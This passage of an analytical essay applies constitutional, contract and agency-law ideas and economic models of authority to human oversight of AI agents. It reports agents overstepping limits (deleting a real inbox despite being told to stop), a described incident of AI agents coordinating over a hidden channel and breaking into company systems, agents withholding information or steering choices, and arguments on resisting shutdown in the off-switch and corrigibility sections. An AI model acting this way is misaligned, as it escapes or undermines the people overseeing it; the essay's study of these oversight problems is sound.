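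The licence would still be only a legal right, which a court might take months to enforce. To have practical power as well, an agency would need its own copy of the weights, staff who could run and retrain the model, and the supplier's help to keep that copy up to date. Without that help, it would be left with the ageing software that the appeal judges said the Pentagon could not be expected to use.

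## Whether unlisted actions are allowed or forbidden by default

The Pentagon's phrase "any lawful use" permits every unlisted use that no law forbids. A supplier could instead list the permitted uses and require the customer to ask about anything else. A deployer can likewise limit its AI agent to a list of permitted actions or let it do anything that nobody has forbidden.

In constitutional law, enumerated powers are those that a constitution lists and grants to one body. Residual powers are the unlisted ones, which belong to another body. If the office-supplies agent has only enumerated powers, it can buy paper from approved sellers but can't accept a yearly subscription, because subscriptions aren't on its list. It could accept the subscription if it were allowed to do anything that isn't forbidden.

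The deployer can keep the residual control right under either default, because it can cancel the subscription or forbid the next one. The default determines what the agent does before the deployer finds out. A rule against unlisted actions works only if a person or software detects that an action isn't on the list.

### The residue in two constitutions

Under the Tenth Amendment to the US Constitution, powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the federal government nor denies to the states belong to the states or to the people. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), part of an official commentary, explains why the first Congress proposed the amendment. Many of the Constitution's supporters had opposed a bill of rights. They argued that a clause protecting the press was unnecessary, because a government with only listed powers had no power to restrict the press. They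 also argued that such a clause could be dangerous, because readers might infer that the government had other, unlisted powers. Congress meant the amendment to prevent that inference.

A deployer can create the same problem by mixing permissions with prohibitions. Suppose an agent may buy only paper, toner and pens, and somebody adds "do not buy gift cards". The addition doesn't change what the agent may do, but a model trained on ordinary writing might infer that batteries are acceptable.

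Canada, by contrast, gives its federal Parliament power to make laws for "Peace, Order, and good Government" on all matters not assigned exclusively to the provinces (Government of Canada, *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*, section 91). The drafters intended this power to cover areas of law that the original division of powers had missed, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Peace Order and Good Government* (2019).

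Judges have moved the boundary in both countries without any change to these texts. In 1918 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on interstate trade in goods made by children, ruling that it invaded powers reserved to the states. The Court overruled that decision in 1941, describing the Tenth Amendment as "but a truism". By then it was reading Congress's listed power over interstate commerce much more broadly.

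In Canada, section 91 appears to give the federal Parliament very broad power if taken literally, as Monahan and Shaw observe in *Peace, Order, and Good Government*. But the Privy Council in London, Canada's highest court of appeal until 1949, read it narrowly and read the provinces' listed power over "property and civil rights" broadly. The federal residual power still has some force. Canada's Supreme Court relied on it in 2021 to uphold national minimum standards for pricing greenhouse gas emissions, as Bankes, Leach and Olszynski report.

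In each country, the side with the listed powers gained authority for several decades at the expense of the side with the unlisted powers, because judges interpreted the list broadly. People who reserve all unlisted powers over an AI agent could lose authority in the same way if the agent decides what its listed powers include.

### Powers implied by a list

The best-known American case on implied powers is the Supreme Court's *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Congress had created a national bank, and Maryland taxed it. The Constitution's list of federal powers doesn't include creating a bank, and Maryland's lawyer argued that the power to create corporations belonged to the states. Chief Justice John Marshall replied that the list includes powers to tax, borrow and wage war, and that a bank is a reasonable means of exercising them. He also pointed out that the Tenth Amendment doesn't limit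 the federal government to powers "expressly" delegated. The Articles of Confederation had used that word, and the House of Representatives had voted 32 to 17 against including it in the amendment.

Marshall thought a longer list wouldn't have helped. A constitution that described every power and every means of using it would have "the prolixity of a legal code", and the public would probably never understand it. Grossman and Hart give a similar reason for gaps in contracts.

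AI agents need implied powers all the time. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora with beach time and "some cool experiences". Within an hour, the software has booked and paid for everything. To do so, it might have to open airline accounts, hand over passport details, accept cancellation terms and pay deposits, none of which the user mentioned.

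How much the instruction implies depends on what counts as "necessary." Maryland wanted to limit the word to means the government couldn't do without, while Marshall accepted any appropriate means plainly adapted to a permitted end. On Maryland's reading, the agent could buy a flight but probably not choose a better seat. On Marshall's, it could perhaps join a paid travel club to get a lower fare, committing the user to another yearly subscription.

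Two ways of doing the same task can also affect different people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the company's own computers or send them to an outside service. Both methods produce the report, but the second gives the records to another company. Permission to read a document therefore needn't include permission to transmit it, even if transmitting it would help with the task. The paper adds that information an agent finds while working can inform its decisions without giving it authority. An agent may read on a web page that travellers must install an app to finish a booking, but only the user or the deployer can permit the agent to install it.

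Agency law judges unlisted actions by a standard of reasonableness. A human agent has express authority to do what the principal spells out. The agent also has implied authority to take other steps needed to carry out those instructions, and to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. A person hired to manage a shop can order stock even if the contract doesn't mention it, but can't sell the building.

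This standard suits human agents because a court can decide afterwards whether the agent's belief was reasonable, and an agent who guessed badly may have to pay. An AI agent can't pay, so the deployer or the user bears the loss. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* cites a newspaper columnist who let an agent manage parts of his life, and it spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Few people would think he had authorized it to pay that much.

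### Denying access unless somebody has granted it

Computer security has a firmer rule. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that computer systems refuse access unless somebody has granted it. They argued that if somebody leaves an item off a list of permissions, a user who needs access can't get it and soon complains, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions allows access that the system should have refused, and may go unnoticed.

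Many designs for controlling AI agents forbid any action that no rule allows, which programmers call "deny by default". In an example from *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), any agent may read a public document and no agent may delete a user record. Neither rule covers editing a user record, so a separate setting forbids it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) also returns a refusal when no rule matches a request.

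The rule has to be in software that the agent can't change. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the rules and passwords on a separate machine so an agent under an attacker's influence can't rewrite them. By default, it also refuses any tool the rules don't mention.

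Saltzer and Schroeder's argument is slightly weaker for AI agents than for people. A person who can't open a file complains, but an agent may look for another way to reach its goal. An agent blocked from a seller's subscription page, for example, may find the same subscription through a reseller. The deployer should therefore review the refusals even when nobody complains and the tasks are getting done.

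*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that denying by default also leaves a privacy problem. Software that checks an agent's actions has to see some details of each one, and an administrator decides which. If the administrator reveals too many, such as a patient's name on a payment, the software doesn't refuse anything as a result, so nothing alerts the deployer to the mistake.

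The most serious difficulty is the length of the list. Ibrahim and Li (*Overlaying Governance*, 2026) consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform. They would instead list the resources it can use, taking that list from existing permissions where possible. For example, an employee's assistant could open the documents that the employee can open, or edit proposals but not budgets.

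Giving an agent the same permissions as an employee saves a lot of work, but those permissions may be too generous for an agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, observes that employees often refrain from actions they are formally allowed to take because they would be inappropriate or would need somebody else's approval. Organisations rely on this restraint when they give staff broad access. If an agent inherits the access without the restraint, it has more practical power than anyone intended.

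### Defaults that make people reveal information

A default rule can also affect how much people tell each other. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that one side dislikes, instead of the term most people would have wanted. Such a term, which Ayres and Gertner called a "penalty default", gives that side a reason to raise the subject and agree on something else.

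One of their examples is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under this rule, a customer with an unusually large amount at stake is better off telling the carrier about it, so that the carrier can take more care or charge more.

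A ban on unlisted actions similarly makes an AI agent and its deployer share what they know. The agent knows the details of the subscription it was offered, and the deployer knows whether the company wants one. If the agent has to stop, it must present the details before it can continue, and the deployer must say whether the company wants the subscription. If the agent may accept without asking, neither has to tell the other anything.

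Here, though, the penalty falls on the developer. An agent loses nothing from an unfinished task, but customers dislike a product that keeps stopping. The developer could respond by making the agent's questions clearer, or by asking each customer at installation for permission to do everything. A busy customer may agree to that request, and the developer then learns nothing about what that customer wants.

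### What it costs to ask

Suppose an agent takes 100 unlisted actions, one of which would cause a loss of $5,000, and each request for approval costs $2 of somebody's time. Requesting approval for all 100 costs $200. If the reviewer would catch the harmful action with probability r, these requests prevent an expected loss of $5,000 × r. Requiring approval is better than allowing everything if r is more than 200/5,000, or 4 per cent.

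More generally, let p be the share of unlisted actions that are harmful, L the loss from each harmful action, and c the cost of asking once. Asking is better than allowing everything if

r > c/(pL).

| Harmful actions | Loss from each | Cost of asking | Share the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $2 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $10 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | $500 | $2 | 40% |
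| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $2 | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $2 | Asking never pays |

Darapaneni and colleagues' formula for deciding how much to review assumes that reviewers catch every error. The calculation here allows for missed errors, but it leaves out that one error can lead to others. Including that effect would strengthen the case for asking.

The deployer could also refuse every unlisted action without asking anyone. Whether this is better depends on what the harmless actions are worth. If each of the 99 harmless actions is worth v and the reviewer approves them all, the average results are as follows.

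| | v = $20 | v = $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | −$3,020 | $940 |
| Refuse everything | $0 | $0 |
| Ask, and catch 60% of harmful actions | −$220 | $3,740 |
| Ask, and catch 90% of harmful actions | $1,280 | $5,240 |

If each harmless action is worth $20, asking for approval is only as good as allowing everything when the reviewer catches 4 per cent of harmful actions. Asking is better than refusing everything only if the reviewer catches more than about 64 per cent. A low cost of asking is therefore not enough to justify relying on approvals.

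Yan tested how well people without software backgrounds catch an agent's unrequested actions. In the study, 113 participants each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

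The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group. Judging from these figures, the group blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with about 60 per cent in the group that reviewed everything. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't establish why the rules led to worse protection.

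Even with a catch rate of 60 per cent, far above 4 per cent, asking is slightly worse than refusing in the example with $20 actions. Reviewers might also catch a smaller share in ordinary work. More than a third of the actions in the experiment were excessive, and people who see only one harmful request in a hundred may stop reading carefully.

Asking the reviewer about fewer actions could help. Suppose software picks out the 20 riskiest of the 100 actions, and the harmful one is among them 80 per cent of the time. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the harmful actions they see, asking about those 20 saves 0.8 × 0.6 × $5,000 − $40 = $2,360 on average, where $5,000 is the loss from the harmful action and $40 is the cost of 20 reviews. Asking about all 100 would save $2,800 if the reviewer stayed as alert, but only $1,800 if tiredness reduced the catch rate to 40 per cent.

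### How recent systems treat unlisted actions

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a selective approach of this kind. They would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and do little harm if they go wrong. In areas such as health care and critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. Very small tasks could skip most of these arrangements, because the overhead might exceed their value.

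An agent could also earn standing permissions through a good record. This is risky because an agent can improve its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. A hundred correct orders for paper are little evidence of how the agent would handle an unusual contract.

Shajari's scheme marks each type of action as "permit", "prohibit" or "unspecified". An agent can't take an unspecified action if it is "consequential", meaning that it would change something the scheme protects or have a material effect outside it. Consequential actions are therefore blocked whether they are unspecified or prohibited, but the separate label would let a deployer find the gaps in its own rules. Someone still has to decide which actions are consequential. Even asking a seller for a quote, for example, could reveal the buyer's plans.

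Permission for a type of action doesn't guarantee approval of a particular one. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000. It proposes an $8,000 order that also needs clearance from compliance staff. The software holds the order until they give clearance, and refuses it if they withdraw that clearance. Shajari has tested a prototype only with a simulated broker. Some parts of the scheme don't exist yet, including the software check for withdrawn clearance on queued orders.

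Agents can also pass work to other agents. Ibrahim and Li, like Tomašev and colleagues, would narrow the agent's authority at each handoff. If the office-supplies agent uses another agent to arrange a delivery, that agent might get the address and a choice of delivery times, but no power to spend. Narrowing is much easier with a list of permissions. If somebody forgets to pass on a permission, the second agent gets stuck and has to ask, but if somebody forgets to pass on a prohibition, the second agent can do the forbidden thing.

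Outsiders need to know about these limits too. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* cites a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer-service software promised a price the airline didn't want to offer. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a signed "mandate" that states which websites an agent may deal with, which actions it may take, which actions need fresh approval from a person, and when the mandate expires. With each request, the agent would also have to show the website whether a person had approved that specific action. A seller could then refuse a subscription that the mandate didn't cover, and would find it harder to argue later that the agent seemed to have authority.

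The expiry date matters because consent to an action can outlast the context that justified it, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026). A date alone won't catch every case, such as Zhou and Zhang's example of a message waiting to be sent when the recipient's contact details change. Shajari's answer is to number each version of an agent's authority and check the number again just before the action takes effect. If the agent's trading limit falls while an approved order is in the queue, the software rejects the order because it carries the old number.

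## Knowing enough to use the final say

The basic property-rights theory assumes that both sides see a gap when it appears, but the deployer of an AI agent may not see it. The agent reads the seller's terms, so it usually encounters the gap first, and it may carry on without recognising it. The deployer then has the right to decide but doesn't know a decision is needed.

### Whether agents notice gaps and ask

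Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps. One database question asked about "quick pit stops" but didn't say how short a quick stop is. The researchers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but it answered only those about a real gap. The table gives the range of pass rates for four leading models, counting a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

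| | All information supplied | Agent must decide whether to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 86–91% | 5–39% |
| Programming tasks | 67–85% | 1–9% |

Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 per cent when it had only the written task. A deployer who carefully rereads the instructions would probably miss many of the gaps too.

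Newer models do much better. In the current ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores about 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77, roughly twice Opus 4.6's score of about 38. Opus 4.6 scored 24 in the original results, so the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable. Developers can also train this skill. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking about real gaps and avoiding unnecessary questions, and its improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

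However, the test makes asking fairly easy. The agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available, and it will almost certainly fail if it doesn't ask. In ordinary work, an agent can often guess the missing information and finish the task.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied guesses of this kind by agents running software systems. They took 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. The agents worked without human approval. In 56 to 68 per cent of runs where they acted, depending on the model and the software around it, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required. About 68 per cent of their actions were correct and went no further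 than intended when the target was named precisely, compared with about 9 per cent when it was described most vaguely.

The agents took almost no account of the stakes, acting in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64 per cent when it would spread. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question to ask ("which branch?"), while danger alone does not. A person with the final say would want danger to prompt questions more than a missing target does, since a dangerous guess matters more than an unclear one. The software around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program and 10.5 per cent in another program, OpenCode. The models in this study were mostly small, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current agents.

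### Gaps that leave no trace

An agent has even less reason to ask when the missing instruction is a restriction, because the work can go ahead without it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in 20,160 runs, using 48 tasks, five models and four agent programs. They gave the agents each task in full and in versions that left out or blurred the goal, the background or the restrictions, and always judged the result by the full version.

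| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the restrictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows how little a deployer can learn from a finished task. Most runs visibly failed or stopped when the goal was missing, but without the restrictions the agents finished as often as usual, and every finished run had broken a restriction, for example by using an off-limits source of information. It would be unfair to call this disobedience, because nobody had told the agents about the restrictions.

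Huang and colleagues also estimated what the success rate would have been if every agent that asked a question had received the full instructions. It would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when the restrictions were missing, because so few agents asked in that case.

An agent can also ask a question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at set points during a task. On one group of tasks with an unclear goal, the success rate was 40% without the information and 78% when it arrived a tenth of the way through. The rate was only 50% when the information arrived three tenths of the way through, and at seven tenths it made no difference. Missing details about which data to use still helped until about halfway through.

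In a separate set of 300 sessions on office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If a person learns only halfway through that the goal is unclear, they still have the right to choose it, but the agent has already done half the work towards a goal it chose itself.

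### Formal and real authority

The property-rights theory barely addresses holders who lack information. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A company's directors may have the right to reject a project, but if only the managers understand it, the directors will usually approve what the managers propose.

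The model has a principal, who has formal authority, and a subordinate. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. At the start all the projects look the same, and at least one would be so bad for each of them that neither would choose blindly. The decision then goes through four steps:

1. The principal studies the projects and learns what they are all worth with probability E.
2. The subordinate does the same and succeeds with probability e.
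3. The subordinate reports as much of this information as it likes.
4. The principal decides.

An informed principal picks her own favourite project, worth B to her. If she is uninformed but the subordinate is informed, she approves the subordinate's favourite, which is worth a share α of B to her on average. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of studying the projects, the principal therefore expects

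EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The subordinate's favourite is worth b to the subordinate, and the principal's favourite is worth a share β of b. The subordinate expects

Eβb + (1 − E)eb,

less the cost of its effort. The effort pays off only when the principal is uninformed, so an extra unit of e is worth (1 − E)b. Suppose the effort costs be²/1.6. An extra unit then costs be/0.8, and the subordinate's best choice is e = 0.8(1 − E). The more likely the principal is to know the answer, the less the subordinate searches for it.

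With B = 100, the principal's expected payoff becomes 100E + 80α(1 − E)².

| Principal's chance of knowing (E) | Subordinate's chance of knowing (e) | Payoff if α = 0.9 | Payoff if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 72 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 66 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 68 | 60 |

If the principal and subordinate want nearly the same thing (α = 0.9), a little knowledge makes the principal worse off, even ignoring the effort of acquiring it. She improves a few decisions, but the subordinate finds fewer good projects. She does better than in complete ignorance only if her chance of knowing exceeds about 61 per cent. If their interests differ more (α = 0.5), the subordinate's choices are poor enough that extra knowledge always helps her. With these figures, a little knowledge hurts her only when α is above 0.625.

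This result applies when nobody knows in advance which choice is right. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring for known wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, where more checking makes people behave better. Checking that the office-supplies agent hasn't bought gift cards is this kind of monitoring. The model is closer to a case where the agent compares twenty paper suppliers and a person then makes the choice again.

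### Whether an AI system would search less

A human subordinate who expects to be overruled has a good reason to stop looking for projects. An AI agent's effort probably wouldn't fall by default, just as its effort needn't depend on ownership. If e stayed at 0.8 in the example, the principal would benefit from knowing more in both cases. Raising E from 0 to 0.5 would increase the principal's payoff from 72 to 86 when α is 0.9, and from 40 to 70 when α is 0.5.

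Training could reproduce the human pattern. Suppose a developer rewards an agent only when a person accepts its proposal and penalises it for computing time. If reviewers often replace its proposals with their own choices, searching earns less reward, and the agent may learn to search less. None of the experiments described above tested this. The people working with the agent may also try less, since a team has little reason to improve proposals that are rejected every week.

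Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw attention to an AI system's beliefs about the person in charge. Researchers who model human intervention generally assume that the system predicts it from past interventions. On Aghion and Tirole's account, the system should also consider whether the person knows enough to intervene. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that, paradoxically, a person might get better work from a strategic system by staying uninformed. They also ask whether people could have information about a system's performance that the system ignores.

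Staying uninformed would be a poor policy with current systems. It helps only if the agent's choices are close to what the person wants, and the person can't find out whether they are without looking at some of them.

### What the agent tells the person in charge

The subordinate in the model may also have information that would help the principal investigate, and sharing it makes her more likely to be informed. The subordinate gets βb on average if she is informed and eb if she isn't, so it shares the information only if β is greater than e. Suppose its favourite project is worth 10 to it and it has an 80 per cent chance of finding that project, so it expects 8 if the principal is uninformed. It does better by keeping quiet if the principal's favourite is worth only 5 to it, and by telling her if that project is worth 9.

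In the basic model, a subordinate with formal authority has no such reason to withhold information, because nobody can use it to overrule the subordinate. Human authority can therefore discourage an AI system from sharing information, but only if its aims differ from those of the people it works for, which is also when they most need the information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe one such case, in which a robot expects a person to rewrite its reward and withholds information to preserve the old one.

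One possible test of a system's aims is whether it is willing to ask for human input. Human intervention interferes more with the aims of a badly aligned system than with those of a well aligned one, so this willingness might be a sign of good aims. Counting the system's questions wouldn't be enough, because it could ask often about choices on which it already agrees with people and stay silent about the rest. For the same reason, a high score for asking useful questions might not show good aims.

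Aghion and Tirole distinguish "hard" information, which the other side can verify, from "soft" information, which it has to treat as a suggestion. Where hard information is available, even an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful project. For example, a manager who knows nothing about the paper market could refuse any order until the agent supplied the seller's own page showing the total price and the cancellation date. The agent's summary of that page would be soft information.

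### How well people review an agent's decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, or in spite of evidence against it. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of permission requests. This looks like automation bias, but the figure alone can't establish it.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of them harmful. A careful reviewer rejects all five, plus two harmless ones by mistake, and so approves 93 per cent. A reviewer who rejects seven at random has the same approval rate but stops only 0.35 harmful requests on average. A deployer has to know which requests were harmful to tell these reviewers apart.

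Yan's experiment did have that information, and the people who reviewed every action still let through about 40 per cent of the ones that went beyond the user's request. That is better evidence of weak review, but it doesn't isolate automation bias, because the participants may have misunderstood the actions or thought the extra ones were helpful. To measure the bias, researchers would have to show people the same proposal from a machine and from a colleague, or compare their decisions with and without the machine's advice.

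Many people don't review each action an agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to a summary by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, new users let Claude Code act without individual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. Watching for trouble may be a better use of attention than approving every step, but it works only if users can see the trouble. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so people relied heavily on the agent to tell them when it needed their input.

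Sometimes nobody tells the people with the final say what is happening. The economics blog Knowledge Problem describes how, in 2026, a group of AI agents turned an internal software tool into a hidden message channel and coordinated through it for about three months. The agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The people meant to be monitoring them knew little about this until well afterwards.

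Heavy workloads and time pressure weaken review even when everyone is honest. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with more subordinates can give each one less attention. Suppose a supervisor has a 50 per cent chance of understanding each decision when overseeing two agents, but only a 10 per cent chance when overseeing ten. If α is 0.5 and the agents' effort stays at 0.8, the expected payoff from each agent falls from 70 to 46.

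Aghion and Tirole find that a firm can gain from overloading its managers, because an overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere, and subordinates then work harder. If an AI agent works equally hard with or without supervision, the firm gets no such benefit.

They also show that a principal investigates less when an opportunity will soon expire. If an agent reports a discount that ends in ten minutes, its supervisor has time to say yes or no but hardly any time to find out whether the discount is worth having.

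### Choosing from the agent's list

Even an attentive reviewer can choose only among the options she knows about. Park argues that an AI system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal right to sign off. Aghion and Tirole's model already allows for this, because the subordinate decides which projects to tell the principal about.

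Suppose the office-supplies agent finds five offers and ranks them by price per sheet. It shows the manager the three with the highest scores.

| Offer | Value to the company | Agent's score | Shown to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box today | 100 | 20 | No |
| One box next week | 80 | 40 | No |
| One-year subscription | 60 | 90 | Yes |
| Two-year subscription | 30 | 80 | Yes |
| Three-year subscription | 10 | 70 | Yes |

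The manager studies all three, understands them perfectly and picks the one-year subscription. Nobody has overruled her or told her anything false, but she gets 60 instead of 100. The agent needn't have meant to mislead her, since a crude ranking is enough to produce this list.

She can still reject the list or look for offers herself. If looking takes time worth 30, she would gain by looking, because the best hidden offer is worth 40 more. But she has to decide before she knows that. If she thinks she has an even chance of finding such an offer, she expects looking to gain her 20, which is less than her time is worth, so she doesn't look.

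This kind of control may be common. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, which summarises Anthropic's study, when Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so 35 per cent of the time to present a choice between approaches and 13 per cent of the time to clarify a vague request. Presenting a choice is much better than making it silently, but the agent has often already decided what the choice is about. People do add information of their own, however. Their most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32 per cent, was to supply technical context it lacked.

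AI can also make the reviewer better informed. According to Park, it can help managers who are short of time by sorting incoming cases so that they see the important ones, proposing options they wouldn't have thought of, summarising long documents, and answering questions about what would happen under different assumptions. Without such help, a manager might compare only two offers. In the example with α at 0.5 and effort fixed, a tool that raised the manager's chance of understanding a decision from 20 to 50 per cent would increase her payoff from 52 to 70.

 

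The gain may be smaller if the tool and the agent fail in the same ways, as Kolt warned. Suppose the manager alone catches 60 per cent of bad proposals and the tool catches half of those she misses, so together they catch 80 per cent. If the tool is a copy of the model that made the proposals, it may miss all the ones she misses, and the total would stay at 60 per cent. For example, a second agent that also ranked offers by price per sheet would recommend the same three subscriptions.

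A separate system with a different task would help more. Park cites work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on advocates, who each present information selectively but keep one another in check by competing. One agent could argue for the subscription while another, from a different developer, looked for the best reason to reject it. The manager would have more to read, so this makes sense mainly for large or lasting commitments. For smaller ones, she could require the agent to list the offers it left out, with their prices and terms.

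The reviewer will still not understand some proposals. Knowledge Problem summarises a model by Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris of how a weak overseer can govern a stronger agent. In the simplest form of authority in the model, the overseer approves or rejects single proposals. In a broader form, the overseer sets limits and the agent chooses freely within them. A manager who can't compare paper contracts can still forbid any commitment longer than a month. The agent could still leave offers off its list, but it couldn't steer her into a subscription that renews every year.

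## Why an AI system would accept being overruled

The threat of dismissal, backed by the courts, gives the mine's manager a reason to follow the owner's orders. It gives an AI agent no such reason, so the power to overrule the agent must have another basis. The agent may be unable to prevent an override, it may have aims that give it a reason to allow one, or its developer may have trained it to comply even when its own reasoning favors refusing.

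### Keeping the means of resistance out of reach

A deployer that keeps the office-supplies agent's passwords on a separate machine can cancel them whatever the agent's aims are. This practical power doesn't depend on a court. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, accepted that programmers could correct the AI systems of the time similarly, by stopping them and changing their code. They expected this to become harder as systems became able to disable the shutdown code, mislead the people who control the shutdown button, or build successors without one.

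An AI system could have a reason to resist being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if somebody switches it off first. A system could have a similar reason to resist a change to its goals. An agent that aims only to cut the paper bill will expect a higher bill if its deployer changes that aim, even if it knows the deployer never meant to give it that aim.

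Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that would resist if it could, because a system more intelligent than its makers might get round restrictions they thought were secure. They had similar doubts about penalties for deception, which give the system a reason to look for ways of misleading people that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception. These are good reasons not to rely on barriers alone, but a barrier can still help if the system's aims differ from what the developer intended, which is when the other two answers are most likely to fail.

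### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

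Suppose the office-supplies agent is considering the yearly paper subscription. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the subscription is worth 10 to the company and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost the company 20. Accepting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A manager who never makes mistakes would approve the subscription if it was good and stop the agent if it wasn't, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

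If the manager makes the wrong choice with probability q, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − q) − 0.4 × 20q = 6 − 14q.

This is better than switching off as long as q is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent, so the agent should defer even to a fairly careless manager.

If the agent is 95 per cent sure that the subscription is good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5q. Deferring is therefore better only if q is below about 0.095.

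| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring is best if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A manager who errs 20 per cent of the time is equally competent in all four rows, but she keeps the final say in the first two and loses it in the last two because the system is more confident there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a fully rational person, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and it does better not to defer if the person might get the decision wrong.

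The result also depends on the person switching the robot off for a reason. If she pressed the switch at random, the expected value of deferring to her would fall between that of acting and that of switching off, so deferring would never be better than the better of those two options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a system should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also model a more realistic person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, she would wrongly block the good subscription 12 per cent of the time but let the bad one through only 2 per cent of the time. An agent that was 95 per cent confident the subscription was good would still do slightly better by acting without her, because she blocks too many good purchases.

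### Objections to relying on uncertainty

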